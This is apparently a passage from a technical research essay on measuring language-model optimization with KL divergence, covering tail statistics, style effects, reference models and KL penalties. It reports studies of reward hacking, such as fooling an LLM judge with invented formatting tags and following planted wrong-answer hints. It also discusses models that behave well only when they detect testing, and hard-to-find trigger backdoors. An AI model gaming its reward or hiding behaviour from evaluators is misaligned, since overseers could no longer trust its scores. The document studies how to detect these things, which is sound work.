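The documentation for llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a tool for checking how much compression has changed a language model, lists the mean, median, 99th percentile, 99.9th percentile and maximum of the per-token KL divergence. Its results show that a low mean can hide large changes on individual tokens. A roughly 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B had a mean divergence of 0.031 nats from the original and lowered the probability of the correct next token by 0.6 percentage points on average. On the worst token, it lowered that probability by 98.7 points, which implies a divergence of at least 4.3 nats on that token, about 140 times the mean.

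For trained policies, we would want the same statistics per prompt, computed from the divergence of whole responses. The table shows four summaries for the policy that diverges by 50 nats on one prompt in 10,000. We assume that one prompt in 1,000 is high-stakes (such as a request to delete data) and that all the prompts on which the policy diverges are high-stakes.

| Summary | True value | Prompts needed, at 95% confidence |
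|---|---|---|
| Mean over all prompts | 0.005 nats | 30,000 to include an affected prompt |
| 99.9th percentile | 0 nats | 3,000 to reach that percentile |
| Highest divergence | 50 nats | 30,000 to include an affected prompt |
| Mean over high-stakes prompts | 5 nats | 29 to include an affected prompt |

The 99.9th percentile misses the behaviour however many prompts we test, because it occurs on fewer than one prompt in 1,000. It would catch a behaviour that appears on 1% of prompts. The number of trials needed grows quickly further into the tail, which *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. Even with no failures, about 3,000 trials are needed to support the first figure at 95% confidence and 300,000 to support the second.

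Restricting the test to high-stakes prompts takes by far the least compute of the options here. Finding 29 of them in ordinary traffic would require screening about 29,000 prompts, but a simple classifier could do that without running either model. This advantage depends on guessing correctly which prompts matter.

The highest divergence can also be misleading because we have to estimate each prompt's divergence from samples. Suppose the true value is 0.5 nats on every prompt and a single-sample estimate has a standard deviation of 1 nat. The highest of 10,000 estimates will then be around 4.4 nats by chance. We can correct for this by drawing fresh responses for the prompts that ranked highest. Drawing 20 more for each of the top 100 takes 2,000 responses, compared with 200,000 for drawing 20 on every prompt.

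### Inputs missing from the test set

If the test set contains no prompt that triggers the behaviour, all of these statistics will be the same as for a model without it. When 10,000 test prompts show no divergence, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts cause any. A service that handles a billion prompts a day could still receive about 300,000 of them. This bound applies only to prompts from the same source as the test set, and users may change what they ask or deliberately search for prompts that trigger the behaviour.

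A test set may also include a harmful request but not the wording that gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective rewording. They could predict the worst case among unseen prompts from 30% of the rewordings, but they chose that 30% at random, so the unseen prompts included other rewordings of requests they had already tested.

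Wu and Hilton consider a model that looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. But if the trigger is a particular string of 20 random letters, it is one of $2 \times 10^{28}$ possibilities, and a search can't approach it step by step if the model checks the string with a cryptographic hash. Extrapolating from the model's activations avoids the search, but works only if the activations on ordinary inputs carry some information about the trigger.

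*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* makes the same point about forecasts. A forecaster who sees only common inputs can't predict how a model will score on rare inputs if the two sets of scores have little to do with each other. The paper therefore trains the model itself so that its ordinary scores predict its worst ones. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a grid world with rare traps. The training compares forecasts from a small set of inputs with results on a much larger one, so somebody still has to supply the rare inputs during training.

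## How much of the divergence is style?

A model can move far from its base model without optimizing harder for any goal. Training changes its tone, formatting and reply length. It also teaches the model stock phrases for refusing, and often a habit of reasoning aloud before answering. These changes alter token probabilities and so add to the KL divergence, even if the model reaches the same answers.

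Suppose we ask a base model for the capital of Australia, and it names Canberra 60% of the time. One of the possible replies, "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra!", has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that always gives this reply has a divergence of 20.7 nats from the base model. If we record only which city each reply names, the divergence is 0.5 nats, so the other 20.2 nats come from the wording.

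Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe the underlying effect in *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, but they split its probability, so each looks less likely than the answer itself. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the effect by adding up the probability of every wording and subtracting the probability of the wording being scored. For the one-word reply "Canberra", the difference is 30 percentage points.

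### Which tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked at which tokens training changes. They had a chat model answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same query and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Tokens outside the top three, which they called shifted, made up roughly 5% to 8% of the total in three pairs of models.

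The shifted tokens were mostly words that structure an assistant's reply, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the "1" that begins a numbered list. Tokens in apologies and refusals also shifted often, but tokens that state facts rarely did. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it a format. They also found that a system prompt and three well-styled examples were enough for some strong base models to match or beat their chat versions.

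A small share of shifted tokens can produce a large divergence. A token outside the base model's top three has a probability of at most 1/4, so it adds at least 2 bits if the policy always picks it. If ten tokens in a 200-token reply (5%) shift this way, they add at least 20 bits, possibly without improving the answer.

The method also makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model's predictions at each point are conditioned on the chat model's text so far. A prefix such as "Thank you for asking! The" already indicates what kind of reply to continue. The hypothesis itself is vague about what counts as knowledge. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a sharper version, based on the length of the program needed to get a given performance out of a model. Post-training made that program much shorter.

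Words that look stylistic can also determine the substance of a reply. "Sorry" at the start may determine whether the user gets any help. The problem is worse in mathematics, as the token swaps in *Sparse but Critical* show. For the less heavily changed of its two trained models, replacing an average of 38 tokens in each of the base model's answers with the trained model's choices raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%. When the base model's choices were put into the trained model's answers instead, the new tokens were mostly sensible and often looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced, but the reasoning still went wrong. "The" was among the most common words where the models diverged strongly, although they agreed closely at most of its occurrences.

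Even where the models diverged strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues' method would not have counted those tokens as shifted, so it would have missed most of the places where training had changed the reasoning.

Two other studies tried to identify the decisive tokens more directly. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) applied reinforcement learning only to the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next, and kept or improved the gains in reasoning. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) selected tokens by whether training had made them more or less likely, and by how much. Substituting tokens selected this way recovered the trained model's accuracy with fewer replacements than substituting tokens selected by divergence or uncertainty. The size of the divergence at a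 token is therefore only a rough guide to whether the token matters.

### Length

Training on human preferences usually makes replies longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, sorted the replies into groups of similar length, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any gain that remained could not be due to length. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length. The win rates below are against the starting model, according to simulated human judges:

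| Preference data | Average length, before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is not very reliable, because few WebGPT replies from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

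Length alone doesn't explain why the length-only models won. The longest of eight samples from the starting model was even longer on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty also lowered the length-only win rates, to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to fill the extra space with description.

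Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested how well length predicts divergence. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, using methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They then fitted a line to predict each output's log density ratio, which KL divergence averages, from its length. Length explained more of the variation in this ratio for weaker models and for models kept closer to the reference during training. A small divergence may therefore reflect simple features such as length even more than a large one does. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

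### The same accuracy at different divergences

Some training methods cause much more incidental change than others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in two ways on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.4% to 77.2% with a divergence of 0.372 nats per token, while reinforcement learning raised it to 87.8% with less than a quarter of that divergence, 0.084 nats.

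Much of the extra change had nothing to do with the task. Asked to write a resignation email, a fine-tuned model produced 158 tokens that weren't the base model's first choice, including many cases of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The model trained with reinforcement learning produced 14. (These counts aren't adjusted for length, and reasoning aloud makes a response longer.)

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter instruct model. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy on a new task, but reinforcement learning did so with a much smaller KL divergence, even without a KL penalty. They mainly studied forgetting, and found that models that diverged further on the new task lost more of their earlier abilities, whichever method had trained them. The divergence of the original model from the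 trained one, the reverse of the usual direction, predicted forgetting best, but the usual direction did almost as well in a small test case.

In that test case, a small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and has to output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Suppose the original network spreads its answers evenly over the five. A policy that keeps doing so has a divergence of zero, while one that always answers "0" has a divergence of $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats, even though both are always right.

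The divergence is the sum of two terms, one for the difference in scores and one for the difference among outputs with the same score. For a policy that is always correct, the first term is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the reference's answers that are correct, and the second measures how the policy's correct answers differ from the reference's. If the reference is right one time in four, the first term is 2 bits. A policy that always writes the same correct solution, which makes up one in $2^{100}$ of the reference's correct answers, has a total divergence of 102 bits but is no more accurate than an always-correct policy with a divergence of 2 bits.

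Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward finds the accurate policy closest to its starting point, because it samples from the model itself and makes the successful samples more likely. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards solutions the developer supplies, which here came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, much larger models with their own ways of writing. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the source of the training answers mattered more than the algorithm. Of the four training methods they compared, the two that used the model's own samples diverged less, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. In the digit task, a network fine-tuned on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning forgot no more than its teacher had.

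The imitators had only learned to write like another model, but if we read divergence as effort towards a goal, we would conclude that they were trying harder to solve the problems. Divergence is more reliable when we compare checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run, because the second term should be smaller. But neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly, and a policy that settles on one wording increases the second term without becoming more accurate.

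The second term contains everything that the score ignores, which can include harmful behavior as well as style. If the score is whether a program passes its tests, a hidden back door in a passing program counts towards the second term, along with the layout of the comments.

### Comparing outcomes

The simplest way to remove style is to compare what the models did and ignore how they wrote it. We extract the outcome from each response, such as the final answer, the move in a game or the state of the files, then compute the divergence between the two distributions of outcomes. By the data-processing inequality, this divergence can't exceed the one between the full texts. It is also easier to estimate, because there are usually far fewer possible outcomes than texts.

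In Huan and colleagues' results, the imitator's rise from 60.4% to 77.2% correct requires a divergence of at least 0.06 nats for the whole response, and the reinforcement-learning model's rise from 60.4% to 87.8% requires at least 0.18. These are minimums because gains on some problems can cancel losses on others in the average. The reinforcement-learning model's minimum is three times as large, although its divergence per token was less than a quarter of the imitator's. Both minimums are far smaller than the divergence of the full text, which is 42 nats for a 500-token solution at 0.084 nats per token.

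Style can still affect scores through the grader. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a base model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, with a reward for proper formatting, whether or not the answer was right. Its score on MATH500 rose from 1.0% to 27.4%. Presumably the base model could already solve more problems than its score suggested but didn't present its answers as the test required. Comparing outcomes also ignores anything important in the text itself, such as a false account of how the model got its answer.

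### Rewriting outputs in a common style

If we need to score the text, we can have another model paraphrase every output first, including the base model's samples. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, provide a useful test of whether this removes a model's style. They trained a classifier to tell which of four instruct models had written a text, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

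| Treatment of the text | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3% |
| Model told to use plain text without formatting | 91.4% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 92.7% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 57.5% |

Paraphrasing removed little of the divergence. What remains may be partly content, such as which points a model makes and in how much detail, and Sun and colleagues interpret it that way. Summarizing removes much more, but it may also remove whatever the score is meant to measure. A capable paraphraser could also tidy up the base model's clumsy samples. The trained model's outputs would then rank lower among them, making the model look like a weaker optimizer than it is.

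An alternative is to use a distance that takes meaning into account. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Tokens with similar meanings are close together, so a switch from "big" to "large" adds little. Models trained with this penalty won more comparisons in summarization and dialogue than models trained with a KL penalty. As a measurement, though, this distance would give little weight to the tokens in *Sparse but Critical* that looked interchangeable but derailed the reasoning.

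We can also sort tokens by their role in the text. *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes the divergence separately for tokens in factually supported claims and tokens in unsupported ones. This requires labeling the claims, but it avoids guessing a token's role from the word alone.

### Training a control on style alone

A control model learns the style without the goal, and we then check how much of the trained model's change it reproduces. Xin and colleagues' format-only models are controls of this kind. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

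| Starting model | Before training | Format reward only | Correctness reward | Share of gain from format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained for reasoning | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

Learning to present answers properly could account for nearly all of the smaller Qwen model's apparent progress in mathematics, but less than half of Mathstral's. With format training, the smaller Qwen model matched the results of correctness training for about 15 steps, then barely improved. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model. A little supervised training was enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

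Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, built a control for chat training in general. They froze a Llama-2 base model except for its last layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version's predictions. The control could change which words it preferred but not how it processed the text before them. It matched the chat model almost exactly over about the first ten tokens of a reply, but still diverged clearly after that. On average, it recovered 58% of the chat model's gain on grade-school mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness.

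One of their examples shows what the control lacked. When asked for the cost of an order of pastries, the control set out the steps neatly, as the chat model did, and correctly worked out the three amounts as \$204, \$160 and \$330, but it added them up to \$894. The chat model gave the correct total, \$694, which differs from the control's answer by one token, a single digit.

The control also stopped giving harmful answers altogether, just like the chat model, so this test counts refusing as style. But a style control measures how simple a change was to learn, and simple changes can have large effects. For the person asking, a refusal is a completely different outcome from a harmful answer.

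Subtracting the control's divergence from the trained model's also doesn't isolate goal pursuit. If the control is 15 nats from the base model and the trained model is 20, the 5-nat difference isn't necessarily goal pursuit, because the two may have learned different styles. Measuring the trained model's divergence from the control directly is better. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) suggests a way to get a control without retraining. It finds a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to the style post-training adds, and changes the style by intervening on that direction. If a model still scored as highly with that style reduced, the style would not explain its score.

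### When style is the goal

These controls assume that style is incidental, but a model trained to please a judge may be optimizing the style itself. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that human raters tend to prefer clearly structured prose, so training on their ratings selects for headings, lists and bold text. If raters associate em dashes with precise writing, the training selects for those too.

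On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues' ordinary reward model agreed with human preferences 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated with reply length at 0.72. After they balanced the data so that longer replies were no longer preferred more often, the correlation nearly disappeared and agreement fell to 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The ordinary reward model had apparently learned little besides length. If so, a policy that more than doubles the length of its replies is optimizing that reward very effectively, and adjusting for length would hide almost all of that optimization.

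To find out why the style changed, we could repeat the training from the same starting point with a judge whose scores don't depend on length, since neither the original judge's score nor an adjusted one shows the cause. If the replies grow just as long, something else in the training lengthened them. If they stay short, the first model was optimizing partly for length.

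## Which reference model should be used?

Suppose a trained model always gives the same answer to a question. Its KL divergence from a reference is then minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the reference gives that answer, so the result depends on which earlier model we pick:

| Reference | Probability of the answer | Divergence (bits) | Training it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01 | 6.6 | Everything since pretraining |
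| Instruct model | 0.2 | 2.3 | The reward phase alone |
| Last checkpoint | 0.8 | 0.3 | The latest stretch |

If the answer also scores higher than every alternative, these numbers are its ranks as well. The model behaves the same way in all three rows.

We should use the base model as the reference to measure how far the finished model is from ordinary text prediction. But the 6.6 bits measured against the base model include the effect of learning to answer questions at all. To find out what reinforcement learning did, we should use the instruct model it started from. Comparing with the previous checkpoint helps us detect a sudden change during training, but not slow drift, because a checkpoint saved one step ago is always close to the current model.

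Using the instruct model as the reference can also make optimization harder to detect. If a developer trained the instruct model on answers from a heavily optimized teacher, it may have learned the teacher's habits before reward training began. If reward training then changes the model little, the final model will look mildly optimized compared with the instruct model but extremely optimized compared with the base model.

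### Divergences from successive references don't add up

The divergences of the separate training stages don't generally add up to the total divergence. Suppose that training in our example left the relative probabilities of all the other answers unchanged. The instruct model then diverges from the base model by 0.6 bits, the last checkpoint from the instruct model by 1.2 bits, and the final policy from the last checkpoint by 0.3 bits. These sum to 2.1 bits, but the final policy diverges from the base model by 6.6 bits.

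The correct decomposition is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{instruct}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{instruct}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right].$$

The last term is 4.3 bits here. It differs from the instruct model's own divergence of 0.6 bits because it averages over the *policy's* outputs. The instruct model gives the answer only a fifth of the time, so the answer's large density ratio gets much less weight in the instruct model's average.

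The sum can also be too large. If one stage of training teaches a model to open with a greeting and a later stage removes the habit, both stages have a positive divergence, but the final model may match the original exactly. The divergences do add up for successive quantilizers that use the same score. Taking the top quarter of a distribution, and then the top quarter of that quarter, leaves the top sixteenth, whose divergence of 4 bits is the sum of the 2 bits from each step.

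We can't convert a divergence from one reference model into a divergence from another. Suppose the instruct model gives each of two answers 20% of the time, while the base model gives the first 1% of the time and the second 50%. A policy that always gives the first answer is 2.3 bits from the instruct model, and so is a policy that always gives the second. But the first policy is 6.6 bits from the base model, while the second is 1 bit from it.

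### Frozen, updated and missing references

In classic training from human feedback, the reference is a frozen copy of the supervised model, which has learned from examples to follow instructions. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, still teaches this arrangement, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as typical. The supervised model suits this role because developers usually train the reward model on its outputs.

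A frozen reference also restricts how much the policy can learn, so some methods let the reference move. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Their method, TR-DPO, either blends the policy's parameters into the reference at every step or copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, giving the policy a weight of 0.6 in each blend was among the best settings. At that weight, the original model's share of the reference falls to about 0.01% after ten steps.

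As with BOND's moving anchor, the total change must be measured from the original model, so Gorbatovski and colleagues calculated divergence from the supervised model where training began. At the same divergence from that model, TR-DPO's replies scored higher than ordinary DPO's on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

Others reset the reference less often. ProRL, the long training project described earlier, copied the current policy into the reference when the reward stopped improving. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that resets were originally meant to stop the KL term from dominating the reward. They also show that $i$ rounds of training, with a reset between rounds, have the same ideal result as one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$ towards the first reference,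 because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{R/\beta}$.

The total divergence can therefore grow much faster than the number of rounds. If scores under the original reference are normally distributed and every round moves the policy 1 nat from its latest reference, ten rounds move it 100 nats from the original. Each round raises the average score by 1.4 standard deviations, so ten rounds raise it by 14, and the divergence grows with the square of that increase.

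Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and resets have effects that a weaker penalty doesn't reproduce. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize posts and had a stronger reward model compare the results with reference summaries. Resetting the reference model raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty strength did as well. Resets made almost no difference for one of the four models, and TR-DPO did about as well as DPO in the same tests. When the researchers trained general assistants, resets were no better overall than a fixed penalty.

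Many recipes for reasoning models now have no KL penalty. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, which raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's score on AIME 2024 from near 0% to 50%. Its developers reasoned that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. They did keep a limit on each batch, where the training objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it is 28% above its value in the copy of the policy that generated the batch. But the copy is refreshed for every batch, so increases can compound, and twenty increases of 28% multiply a probability by almost 140.

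As of 2026, practice varies in whether a KL penalty is used and which model serves as the reference. *FIPO* (2026) uses DAPO as its main baseline, and *CFPO* (2026) tests its method on both DAPO and GRPO, which, unlike DAPO, has a KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference late in training, when the model has to reason almost entirely in a new language. Removing both the reset and the penalty substantially lowered performance. *ARMOR* (2026) continues training an already trained model and uses the best version so far as the reference.

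Whether dropping the penalty is wise depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small instruct models on grade-school mathematics, rewarding them either by a fixed rule or by the verdict of another language model. Even though the judge could see the correct answer, models trained without a penalty learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives their true accuracy:

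| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Divergence is just as worth measuring without the penalty, but developers have one less practical reason to measure it, because the training program no longer has to run the reference model on every output, which can take a lot of compute. Developers who want to measure divergence later can do so only if they kept the starting model.

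### Problems with the base model as a yardstick

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as a predictor of whatever its data collection would have recorded. On this view, a prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. A mathematics problem on its own could come from an exam paper, in which case the most likely continuation is the next problem.

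Suppose the base model attempts a problem 5% of the time when it sees only the question and 80% of the time after three worked examples. If a quarter of its attempts succeed either way, a correct answer counts as 6.3 bits without the examples and 2.3 bits with them. The 4-bit difference comes entirely from how often the base model attempts the problem. Examples make the comparison fairer if we want to measure problem-solving. But they also change the reference distribution, and very good examples may teach the base model part of what we wanted to credit to training.

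Temperature can matter just as much. Suppose the base model chooses between three one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and the policy always gives the third:

| Sampling from the base model | Probability of the third answer | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Temperature 1 | 1% | 6.6 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.02% | 12.3 |
| Temperature 1, keeping only the top 70% of probability | 0 | infinite |

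DAPO's developers evaluated their model with the last setting, which drops the least likely tokens. Temperature 1 with no tokens dropped is the natural default for a reference, since it uses the probabilities the model learned. If people will use the policy at a lower temperature, we should measure the policy at that temperature, but that is no reason to change the reference's temperature.

Base models also change from one generation to the next. Web text now includes a lot of AI-written material, and developers deliberately add worked solutions to pretraining data. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) is about models that have already memorized the answers to their reinforcement learning problems. If an older base model solves a problem once in 100 tries and a newer one that has seen the solution succeeds half the time, a policy that always succeeds scores 6.6 bits against the older model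 and 1 bit against the newer one. The second score is lower because the newer base model has already learned a solution someone else found, not because the policy is optimizing less.

Undesirable behaviour can also be unsurprising under the base model. If the pretraining data contain many transcripts of chatbots flattering their users, a policy that flatters will appear only mildly optimized. Using problems written after the data were collected avoids memorized answers, but it doesn't remove habits that the base model learned from AI-written text.

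Outsiders often can't compare a product with its base model, because the leading laboratories seldom release their base models. They could use an open base model from another developer, but the divergence would then also reflect differences between the two developers' data and training methods. A rank is easier to interpret here, since it at least shows whether the policy's outputs score better than the other model's. Outsiders can also compare two released versions of the same product, but the result doesn't measure the distance from a base model.

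### Should the reference share the policy's prompt?

Most deployed models receive a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's message. Suppose the policy's prompt includes an instruction to answer in French. If the reference model doesn't get that instruction and answers in French once in 1,000 replies, the policy scores about 10 bits just for following the instruction. The obvious fix is to give both models the same prompt, so that any remaining differences come from their parameters.

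That rule fails when somebody has optimized the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, November 2026) improved a model's reward without changing its parameters. A second, stronger language model read the first model's answers and rewards, proposed revised system prompts, and kept revising the ones that worked. In one test, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for giving that answer. The best prompts told the model to look for the hint and follow it. With them, the model gave the hinted answer on 94% to 100% of the questions with hints, depending on the kind of hint.

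A reference with the same parameters and the same optimized prompt as the model is the same policy, so the divergence between them is zero and the model's outputs rank as ordinary. Suppose instead that the reference uses the starting prompt and chooses the hinted answer 10% of the time. Raising that rate to 98% then requires a divergence of at least 3.1 bits on each hinted question.

There is no deep reason to count optimization only when it changes parameters. Hubinger and colleagues treat prompting and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as two ways of conditioning the same predictor. Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model as the prompt search, but in two of the three tests it earned a reward that no prompt fully matched. Biddulph and Carroll point out that coding tools already rely heavily on stored memories, skills and user preferences. An agent that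 keeps notes on what earned a high reward could become a stronger optimizer while its parameters stay fixed.

A sensible compromise is to share with the reference any text that expresses what the user or operator wants, but to give it the starting version of any text that was selected for its reward. We can also rank the prompt itself, for example by asking the stronger model for 1,000 prompts before it has seen any rewards and counting how many get at least as much reward as the optimized prompt. This measures how selective the search was, regardless of how much the prompt changed individual answers.

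Another option is to isolate the effect of suspicious instructions by removing only those instructions and using the cleaned prompt for the reference. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model clean prompts this way. In a word-puzzle test, the model was supposed to criticize its own answer but earned more reward if it didn't. It avoided honest criticism 47% of the time with the optimized prompts and 25% of the time after cleaning. When the cleaner had only a general definition of reward hacking, it didn't recognize an instruction to leave out the criticism as a hack, and the rate after cleaning was 43%. Using that cleaner's prompts for the reference would have made the optimized prompts look almost harmless.

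### Ordinary behaviour and trusted behaviour

A reference model used to measure how unusual a policy's choices are must describe ordinary behavior accurately, but it doesn't have to be safe to imitate. A base model that sometimes writes insecure code will therefore do. Taylor's bound on a quantilizer's harm, however, is useful only if the reference rarely does harm. A developer might use the base model for the measurement and a carefully checked instruct model for the bound.

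Updating the reference can stop it from working as a safeguard. In our first example, the last checkpoint already gave the answer 80% of the time. If that answer is an exploit, resetting the reference to that checkpoint makes the KL penalty discourage the policy from unlearning it. So developers should test a checkpoint for exploits before making it the reference.

Even a harmless reference may not be good enough to stay close to. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that a divergence penalty can reach near-optimal results only if the reference or the proxy reward is already good enough. One of their tests is a small grid world where an agent should water all the tomatoes, but visiting a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. The reference waters only some of the tomatoes. At every penalty strength,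 the agent either stays close to the reference and leaves the rest dry, or moves further away and learns to go to the sprinkler.

They also used traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose simulations from Laidlaw and colleagues' work, where divergence penalties had prevented reward hacking. Some of the references now came from only a few demonstrations, and none of the divergence penalties they tried gave good results. Instead, they compared the optimized policy's behaviour with the reference's, collected simulated human preferences between the two, and used these to correct the proxy reward. By the end of training, this matched or beat every alternative they tested, even when the reference was a randomly initialized policy, so a reference can be useful for comparison even if it would be a bad policy to imitate.

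Distance from a *bad* reference is no safer as a target. *To Reason or to Fabricate* considers training a model to diverge from a policy that represents reasoning shortcuts, but rejects KL divergence as the measure. This is partly because the model could make the divergence arbitrarily large by producing outputs that the shortcut policy almost never produces, whether or not their reasoning is sound.

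### What to report

Since no single reference answers every question, a measurement should include several, chosen before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a developer can make the same model look mild by choosing a late checkpoint, or a critic can make it look extreme by choosing a base model without examples. For the policy in our first example, a useful report might look like this, with every reference sampled at temperature 1 and no tokens dropped:

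| Reference | Prompt | Probability of the answer | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Question only | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| Base model | Three worked examples | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| Instruct model | Starting system prompt | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Instruct model | Policy's system prompt | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Last checkpoint | Policy's system prompt | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The differences between rows are informative here because the policy has only one output. Worked examples account for 2.3 of the 6.6 bits, and the revised system prompt makes the answer twice as likely under the instruct model, a difference of 1 bit. For a policy with varied outputs, we can make the same comparison by averaging log density ratios over its samples. One set of samples from the policy is enough for all the references, since we only have to compute their probabilities under each one. Ranks take more compute because we have to draw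 fresh samples from every reference.

The report should identify the exact checkpoints and give the full prompts, the policy's sampling settings and the limit on response length. It should also spell out the direction of the KL divergence, because the value depends on it and the usual names are ambiguous. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the divergence of the policy from the reference "forward KL", while *ARMOR* calls it "reverse KL".

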